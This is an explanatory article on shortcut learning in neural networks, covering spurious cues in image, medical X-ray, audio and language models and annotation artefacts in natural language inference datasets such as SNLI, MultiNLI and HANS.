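# Shortcut learning in neural networks: annotation artefacts, dataset biases and why gradient descent favours them

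## What is shortcut learning, and where has it been seen?

Shortcut learning happens when a trained model relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but is not part of the task its designers intended. In the standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so an image-recognition network can get most cows right by detecting grass. Such a network will misclassify a cow on a beach. Ordinary testing does not expose the problem because the test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, and the cows in them also stand on grass.

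Researchers had long described versions of shortcut learning under names such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped these under one term and gave a definition that papers from 2026 still cite. The definition relies on a few basic ideas about how networks learn.

### How a classifier learns

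A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels ("cow", "horse" and so on). In a neural network, this function has many adjustable weights, often millions. A feature is any property of the input that can affect the output, such as an edge, a colour, a word or the outline of an animal. Engineers once wrote features by hand, but in a modern network the layers compute them, and training determines which features they compute.

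Training starts from examples with known labels. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the label, and the usual choice for classification is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Averaged over $n$ training examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and with $\theta$ standing for all the weights, this gives

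$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Gradient descent lowers the loss $L$ in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which takes far less computation than using the whole set. Examples that the model already classifies correctly with near certainty contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

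Any change of weights that raises the probability of the correct labels lowers the loss in this formula, whether the network uses the cow, the grass or some other feature of the image.

To check the result, developers hold back a random sample of the data and measure accuracy on it. This is an in-distribution test, because the held-back examples are new to the model but come from the same process as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses examples collected or built differently, such as photographs of cows on beaches. Good in-distribution accuracy rules out overfitting, in which a model in effect memorises its training examples, but it doesn't guarantee good accuracy on out-of-distribution examples.

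### Which rules count as shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule for assigning labels to inputs that passes an in-distribution test but fails out of distribution. They reach this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Most rules fail even on the training set. Of those that fit the training set, some overfit and fail the in-distribution test. The rules that pass include both shortcuts and the intended solution, which keeps working when conditions change.

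"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In every training image, the star is at the top right or bottom left, and the moon is at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these images correctly, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. A three-layer network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, did very well on new images with the same layout. When position no longer matched class in the test images, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by position.

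Nothing in the training images contradicted that rule. The preference for shape came from the people who set the task, and the paper acknowledges that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". People disagree about whether some cues, such as words in film reviews, belong in the intended rule. The result also depended on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned this shortcut.

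A more formal definition comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label $y$ that the core part lacks; during deployment it carries none:

$$y \not\perp z_{\text{spurious}} \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad y \perp z_{\text{spurious}} \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}.$$

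Here $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Shortcut learning is then reliance on $z_{\text{spurious}}$. Taken literally, this definition excludes the stars and moons example. Shape alone determines the label there, so position adds no information once the shape is known, yet the network used position anyway. A learner that minimises training loss has a statistical reason to use a cue that adds information, but when a cue adds none, the reason must lie in the network or in how it trains.

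### A cue in the data, a cue in use, a cue that fails

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a cue exists in a dataset, which counting can settle. The second is that a model uses the cue. Showing this takes some kind of intervention, in which researchers change the cue, keep everything relevant to the task fixed, and see whether the output changes. The third is that the cue fails, which depends on the conditions in which people apply the model. For example, relying on grass to detect cows does no harm as long as every cow is in a field.

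The classic case of shortcut learning is Clever Hans, a horse whose owner exhibited him in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen people correctly concluded that no trickery was involved. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst published tests showing that Hans relied on a visual cue from the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when blinders blocked his view. He also failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst found that people tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, which was his cue to stop.

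A similar case involves laboratory rats, though it is less well documented because Geirhos and colleagues learned of it through a personal communication in the early 1990s. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

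Tanaka and colleagues ran the same kind of check on models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given mathematical function, using summary statistics of the function's values. Some algorithms depend only on the order of those values, so stretching the scale without changing the order does not affect their behaviour and should not affect the predictions either. But the stretching cut $R^2$, the share of variation that the model accounts for, from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to statistics that the stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both the original and the stretched functions.

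### Texture and shape in photographs

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape's class 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard CNN, gave the texture's class 77.9% of the time.

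Much of this texture bias comes from the training data. Networks restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, had the right ImageNet class among their top five guesses for 70% of images. Local detail is therefore often enough to classify images in that dataset. Retraining ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every image had the texture of a randomly chosen painting raised the share of answers based on shape rather than texture from 22% to 81%, with no change to the architecture.

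Researchers now dispute whether "texture" is the right word for what these networks use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the method for combining images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthens that cue. They add that the human participants answered by clicking on icons of silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. They instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a smoothing filter removed texture. When they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, the network kept only 28% of its accuracy, while people kept 76%.

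The 80% is less decisive than it looks, because the team's own tests found that this type of filter leaves about half of the texture signal in place. But the original score has problems too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network which recognises the shape in 8% of the mixed images and the texture in 2% gets the same "shape bias" as one which recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all their classes, the networks named the shape in 4% of the mixed images and the texture in 21%, so the ratio was calculated from only about a quarter of the answers.

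The 2018 headline claim was too broad. Older convolutional networks do depend on small local patterns much more than people do, but changes to training reduce this dependence. For example, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled images.

### Birds and backgrounds

Backgrounds allow a cleaner test of shortcut learning than an elephant's skin does, because a background is not part of the animal. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for this test by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

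Bird type and background define four groups. The background predicts the correct label in the majority groups (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land) and the wrong label in the minority groups (waterbirds on land, landbirds on water). The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

Worst-group accuracy is used because the average can hide large differences between groups. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training set, but 60.0% in the worst group. A rule that ignored the bird and went by the background would average 95% and score zero in both minority groups. The network's average is only 2.3 points higher than that, but its worst-group score shows that it relies on the background only in part. Some of the shortfall may come from class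 imbalance, since waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images and networks tend to do worse on rarer classes even without a misleading background.

Because the correlation in Waterbirds was introduced deliberately, Sagawa and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring one in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so gender predicts hair colour. The network's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

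Both datasets remain standard benchmarks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both, and on a copy of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Because some of the original labels were wrong, a little of the model error reported in older papers was probably due to labelling mistakes.

### Hospitals in chest X-rays

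The most complete evidence comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

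A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The drop probably occurred because pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at the NIH (1.2%), which made the hospital a strong predictor of the label. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

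A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right helped, but the network could identify the hospital without them. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of these were each enough to identify an NIH scan with at least 95% confidence.

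One sign that the pneumonia network used the cue is its weaker performance inside a single hospital system, where the cue is useless. It scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, far below its 0.931 on the pooled data. A controlled experiment by Zech and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two.

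| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two sources | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network scored higher on images from its training hospitals and lower on images from Indiana. The gap almost disappeared when the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia. The Indiana column is imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia (the 95% interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the pattern holds whichever training hospital had the higher rate.

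Testing a network at another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube. Since hospitals everywhere use this treatment, the network might do well on an external test and still miss a patient who arrives in the emergency department and doesn't have a tube yet. An out-of-distribution test reveals a shortcut only if the correlation behind it doesn't hold in the test data.

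Later work suggests the problem persists. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that networks performed well within each dataset but consistently poorly across datasets, and that the size of the drop depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network design. *RoentMod*, a paper on synthetically altered chest X-rays, lists markers of the care setting, signs of the patient's age and sex, and devices such as pacemakers among the established sources of shortcuts.

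Large general-purpose medical models also encode information about where an X-ray was taken and on what equipment. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier, trained on the models' internal representations of X-rays, identified the scanner's manufacturer among 15 with 85.7% accuracy and the institution among 37 with 46.6%. A diagnostic model built on these representations could easily use this information, but the result is not evidence that a diagnosis depends on it.

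Using only one machine doesn't guarantee protection either. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a paper on a technique that forms images from sound waves set off by light, warns that sensors drift and software changes over time. If a clinic enrols its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, a model can learn to predict the disease from the drift.

### Sounds that occur together

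In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used recordings of five kinds of sound: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. They paired each with another sound that often accompanies it, such as a woman speaking for liquids, and built two datasets for each pair. The companion sound was in every clip of the target class in one dataset and in none of them in the other. The clips of the remaining four classes were the same in both datasets and never contained the companion sound. Each dataset had 500 clips per class.

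They then trained a small network on the clips with the companion sound, using features from a larger pretrained audio model, and tested it on clips with and without that sound. They scored it by averaging its accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

| Target and companion | Test clips with the companion | Test clips without it |
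|---|---|---|
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |

Without the speech, the liquid detector scored not far above 0.5. A network trained on speech-free clips scored 0.829 on the same test, so a network could learn the sound of liquid from 500 clips. The first detector mostly failed to learn it because speech was available during training.

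In that dataset, the clock predicted the dog as perfectly as speech predicted liquid, but removing the clock made no measurable difference. A perfect correlation was enough to produce a shortcut in the other four cases but not in this one. The reason may be that barking is easier to pick out than a ticking clock, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

Language models also take shortcuts. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave hospital discharge summaries to LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open language model from 2024, and asked whether the patient had each of 16 diseases for which gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis. They then changed a single gender word and left the clinical evidence alone. Between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers changed, depending on the disease, with the highest rate for hypertension. This is direct evidence that the model uses gender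 as a cue, but little evidence of where it learned the association, which presumably came from somewhere in its enormous training text. Such cues are easier to trace in smaller datasets. In those for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, researchers have traced them to the habits of the people who wrote the sentences.

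## How do annotation artefacts get into language inference datasets?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. For the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" is an entailment.

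Researchers wanted to test whether a model understands sentences, and language inference seemed to require little else. Training neural networks on this task took hundreds of thousands of examples, so researchers paid members of the public to write them. Annotation artefacts are the patterns that such writing or labelling leaves in a dataset.

### How crowd workers wrote the sentences

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,152 pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photograph's caption, which served as the premise, but not the photograph itself. The worker then wrote three new captions: one that was definitely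 true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples, so the three labels are almost equally common.

For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possibly true one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

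Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same method to build MultiNLI, which has about 433,000 pairs from 387 workers. Its premises come from ten kinds of text, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. The training set and the "matched" test set cover only five of these, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

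Both teams checked the labels by asking four more workers to label each test example. In 98% of cases, at least three of the five labels agreed. This check can catch wrong labels but not artefacts, because thousands of correctly labelled examples can share a pattern.

### Guessing the label without the premise

The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that receives only one of them should do little better than always giving the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that receives only the hypotheses. They used fastText, a simple classifier that considers only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text.

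| Test set | Always the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The two MultiNLI scores differ only slightly, which shows that the cues work almost as well on kinds of text that were absent from the training set. Most of the cues must therefore come from how people write hypotheses rather than from the subject matter.

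In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network. People had written the hypotheses in only two of these, SNLI and MultiNLI. In five others, people had only labelled the pairs, and researchers had automatically converted the remaining three from data for other language tasks. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The largest gain was on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%.

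The four datasets without a gain are also the four smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the network may have had too little data to find their cues. Automatic construction doesn't prevent artefacts either. In one converted dataset, FrameNet Plus, many of the false hypotheses were made by replacing a word with one that has a different meaning, which often broke the grammar ("That is the way the system creations"). Poliak and colleagues inspected samples of 50 hypotheses and found that 88% of those the network correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

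A high hypothesis-only score can also reflect knowledge about the world rather than artefacts. Another converted dataset has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which a classifier can get right by learning which kinds of things are sentient. This explanation is much less plausible for SNLI, because you can rarely tell from general knowledge whether a man in an unseen photograph is asleep.

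The score also depends on the classifier. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, trained T5-XXL, a much larger language model, on hypotheses alone and reached 70.9% on SNLI and 64.2% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI score is about ten points above fastText's, so fastText had missed many of the dataset's cues. T5-XXL even scored 52.6% on Adversarial NLI, whose workers had to write hypotheses that fooled existing models. A hypothesis-only baseline therefore gives a minimum for how much of a dataset a model can solve without the premise.

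### Telltale words and lengths

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}.$$

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would do so if they were independent. PMI is zero for a word unrelated to the label and positive for one that occurs with it more often than chance. A word that occurs only once always has a high PMI with its label, so the team added 100 to every count, which moves rare words down the ranking.

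| Label | Words with high PMI | Likely writing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, various | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Add a plausible detail or reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | Negate the premise, or describe something incompatible with it |

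The strategies in the last column are inferred from the words, but they explain some odd entries. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity a photograph might show, and "cat" is probably there because many captions describe dogs.

Some of these cues are very reliable. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the SNLI training hypotheses, all of them in contradictions. "Is sleeping" occurred 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions. But "nobody is" appears in only about 1% of SNLI's contradictions, so a classifier needs many such cues to reach 67% accuracy.

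Some cues are phrases. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps between them. In SNLI, 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "tall human" were neutral, and 96.4% of those containing "in this picture" were entailments. A classifier that used only these patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, while one that used only single-word cues scored 60.2%.

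Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. This fits the strategies in the table, because adding a detail lengthens a sentence. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise, since the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of other examples. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI, possibly because its texts are more varied.

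### Did the instructions cause the artefacts?

The example about the two dogs contains several of SNLI's artefacts. Its entailment replaces "dogs" with "animals", drops the number and adds "outdoors". Its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues conclude that reading the example probably primed the workers to write similar sentences.

The evidence for priming is circumstantial, since no second group of workers wrote captions for the same photographs after reading a different example. MultiNLI is a rough comparison, because its workers read different examples and different kinds of premises. Its top words for entailment include "some" and "various" but not "outdoors" or "animal", and negation still indicates contradiction. The example and the photographs may therefore explain particular words, while the broader strategies seem to come from the task itself.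 A worker who has to write a false sentence quickly can always negate the premise, and as Poliak and colleagues point out, the task did not reward less obvious contradictions.

### A model of biased writing

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give a simple mathematical model of how such habits skew a dataset. They assume that in unbiased data no single word favours any label, an assumption more plausible for NLI than for some other tasks.

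Take two labels, A and B, and a word that is equally common under both. A writer thinks of sentences at random. Whenever the word turns up in a sentence with label B, the writer discards the sentence with probability $r$ and thinks of another. Half of the sentences with the word have label A, and the writer keeps them all. The other half have label B, and the writer keeps a fraction $1-r$ of them. Among the sentences with the word that end up in the dataset, the share with label A is

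$$p(A \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With no bias ($r = 0$) this is 0.5. It rises to 0.667 if the writer discards half of the sentences that pair the word with B ($r = 0.5$), and to 1 if the writer discards all of them, which is roughly the value for "nobody" in SNLI. Gardner and colleagues intend the model to describe the resulting dataset, and don't claim that people really write by discarding sentences.

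Collecting more data does not remove the bias. If the word occurs $n$ times, the observed share of label A varies around $1/(2-r)$ with variance

$$\frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2\, n}.$$

Increasing the dataset size $n$ reduces the variance but does not move the centre, so it only makes the estimate of the biased value more precise. A test set from the same writers has the same bias, so a model scores higher on it by using the cue.

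To decide whether a skew could be due to chance, Gardner and colleagues use a z-test. It compares the observed share $\hat p$ with the share $p_0$ expected without bias, and divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Suppose $r = 0.5$, the word occurs 100 times and the observed share is 0.667. With two labels, $p_0$ is 0.5, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/100} = 0.05$ and $z = 0.167/0.05 \approx 3.3$. An unbiased word would score this high less than once in 2,000 tries.

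That is strong evidence for one word chosen in advance, but SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and about a dozen would pass this threshold by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the required $z$ to about 5. A word with $r = 0.5$ would need roughly 220 occurrences to reach it.

Many words in SNLI pass this stricter test (with $p_0 = 1/3$, since there are three labels). Some are common words that are only slightly skewed towards one label. A PMI ranking tends to miss these because, when the labels are balanced, it depends only on how skewed a word is. "For" and "to" score highest for the neutral label, and they often introduce a purpose, as in "to catch a stick". "There" scores highest for entailment.

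$z$ grows with the square root of $n$, so a larger dataset will have more artefacts by this test even if its writers' habits are no worse. The test shows that a skew is real, but the share $\hat p$ better indicates how useful the word is as a cue.

Hiring more writers reduces artefacts only if their habits differ. If one writer overuses a word for one label and another overuses it for a different label, the two habits may cancel out. Habits that come from shared instructions, source material or the wider culture do not cancel out. SNLI had more than six times as many workers as MultiNLI, but its artefacts are stronger.

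### Why deleting the easy examples can backfire

Gururangan and colleagues warn that trying to remove artefacts by filtering out the training examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right can replace one artefact with another. Suppose that "no" occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 800 are contradictions, 100 are neutral and 100 are entailments. A classifier that has learned to associate "no" with contradiction gets the 800 right, so the filter removes them. None of the remaining 200 is a contradiction, so a model trained on them can learn that hypotheses containing "no" are never contradictions.

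Deletion also removes examples that teach real inference. "Animal" is a cue for entailment in SNLI, but a dog is an animal, and a model needs examples to learn this. The problem lies in the proportions of the labels that appear with each cue, not in any single example. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest that balancing each cue across the labels may work better than removing it. Filtering can still help, though. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer skewed words in a subset of SNLI chosen by a different method than in a random sample of the same size.

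### Datasets written by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models SNLI's original instructions and had them write new hypotheses for a third of its training premises. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT, a small language model, on each version of the dataset.

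| Author of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

Wrong labels don't explain the result, because when Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each version by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. GPT-4's hypotheses were accurate but repetitive, and "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Their fuller account, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), reports that a simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the model-written versions, while on SNLI it barely did better than always choosing the most common label.

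The models also reused words from the examples in their instructions. "There", which opens the example of a true caption, became a cue for entailment in GPT-4's version. "Couch", which appears in the example of a false caption, became a cue for contradiction in Mistral's version, where 91% of its occurrences have that label, compared with 81% in the human-written SNLI. The example may have primed people too, although mentioning a couch is also an easy way to contradict an outdoor scene.

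Hypotheses written by GPT-4 contain artefacts similar to those in hypotheses written by crowd workers. A classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI itself. GPT-4 probably did not copy the human hypotheses, since its own shared few words with them for the same premises.

Havaldar and colleagues tried to avoid annotation artefacts when they used Google's Gemini-Pro to write a dataset about implied meaning. At first they requested each type of hypothesis separately. When they added a request for justifications, the neutral hypotheses were much shorter than the others and nearly all the contradictions contained a negation. Requesting all the types together evened out the lengths, but the neutral hypotheses became more outlandish. In the final version, the model wrote one hypothesis and then edited it to produce the others.

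T5-XXL still scored 59.5% on the finished dataset without seeing the premises. Havaldar and colleagues consider this in line with other benchmarks and a sign that the dataset has few artefacts. But its four labels are equally common, so guessing would score 25%. T5-XXL's gain of more than 34 points over that is nearly as large as the gain on SNLI.

*Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) reports that some of its synthetic entailments repeated the premise almost word for word, and that contradictions often just replaced one word with its opposite. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Language models that received only its hypotheses scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. This is limited evidence that the dataset has fewer artefacts, because the models were prompted without training on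 its hypotheses and so had no chance to learn its particular cues.

The clearest evidence that instructions matter comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They had Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 write hypotheses for sentences from new Wikipedia pages under two sets of instructions. The first set followed MultiNLI's and included examples from that dataset. The second prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 pairs remained from the first set and 148 from the second.

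A simple hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 54.3% on MultiNLI's own examples and 65.5% on the new pairs in the same style, where 39% of the contradictions contained a negation word. It scored 41.9% on the pairs written under the stricter instructions. The same people wrote both sets of new pairs, so the change of instructions probably accounts for most of the difference. But the classifier could detect only cues it had learned from MultiNLI, and the stricter instructions, which also produced longer hypotheses, may have introduced new ones.

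## Do models trained on these datasets really use the artefacts?

A classifier that receives only the hypotheses has to use artefacts, but a model that receives both sentences could compare them as intended, use artefacts, or do both. A high hypothesis-only score therefore doesn't show how an ordinary model reaches its answers. Better evidence comes from examples whose artefacts point to the wrong label, and from edited examples.

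### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" examples, which it had not. They then trained three of the best networks of the time on both the premise and the hypothesis, and scored them separately on the easy and hard examples.

| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
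|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The strongest of the three models, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, but its scores on the two parts differed by more than 20 points. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts.

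The gap suggests that models use the artefacts, but it is the weakest of the evidence. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by construction, so a network that gets 72.7% of them right must be learning a good deal from the premise. Hard examples may also be hard for other reasons. For instance, both the hypothesis-only classifier and DIIN will tend to get a pair wrong if it is ambiguous or mislabelled. Because the easy and hard parts contain different sentences, the comparison can't separate the effect of the artefacts from the difficulty of the examples.

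### The HANS test

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) avoided this problem by writing new test sentences. Their dataset, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), tests for three rules of thumb that a model could learn from MultiNLI. All three concern words shared by the premise and hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only classifier could not use them.

| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly labelled as entailed |
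|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

A constituent is also a subsequence, and a subsequence is also a case of lexical overlap, so the heuristics become narrower down the table.

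These heuristics usually work in MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted the training examples each heuristic applies to, and the counts for broader heuristics include the narrower cases.

| Heuristic | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it | Share that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

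The 261 exceptions to the overlap heuristic may do little to stop a model from learning it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation. The other 128 are such a small share of the 392,702 training examples that getting them all wrong would barely raise the average training loss.

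The team behind HANS wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MultiNLI. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

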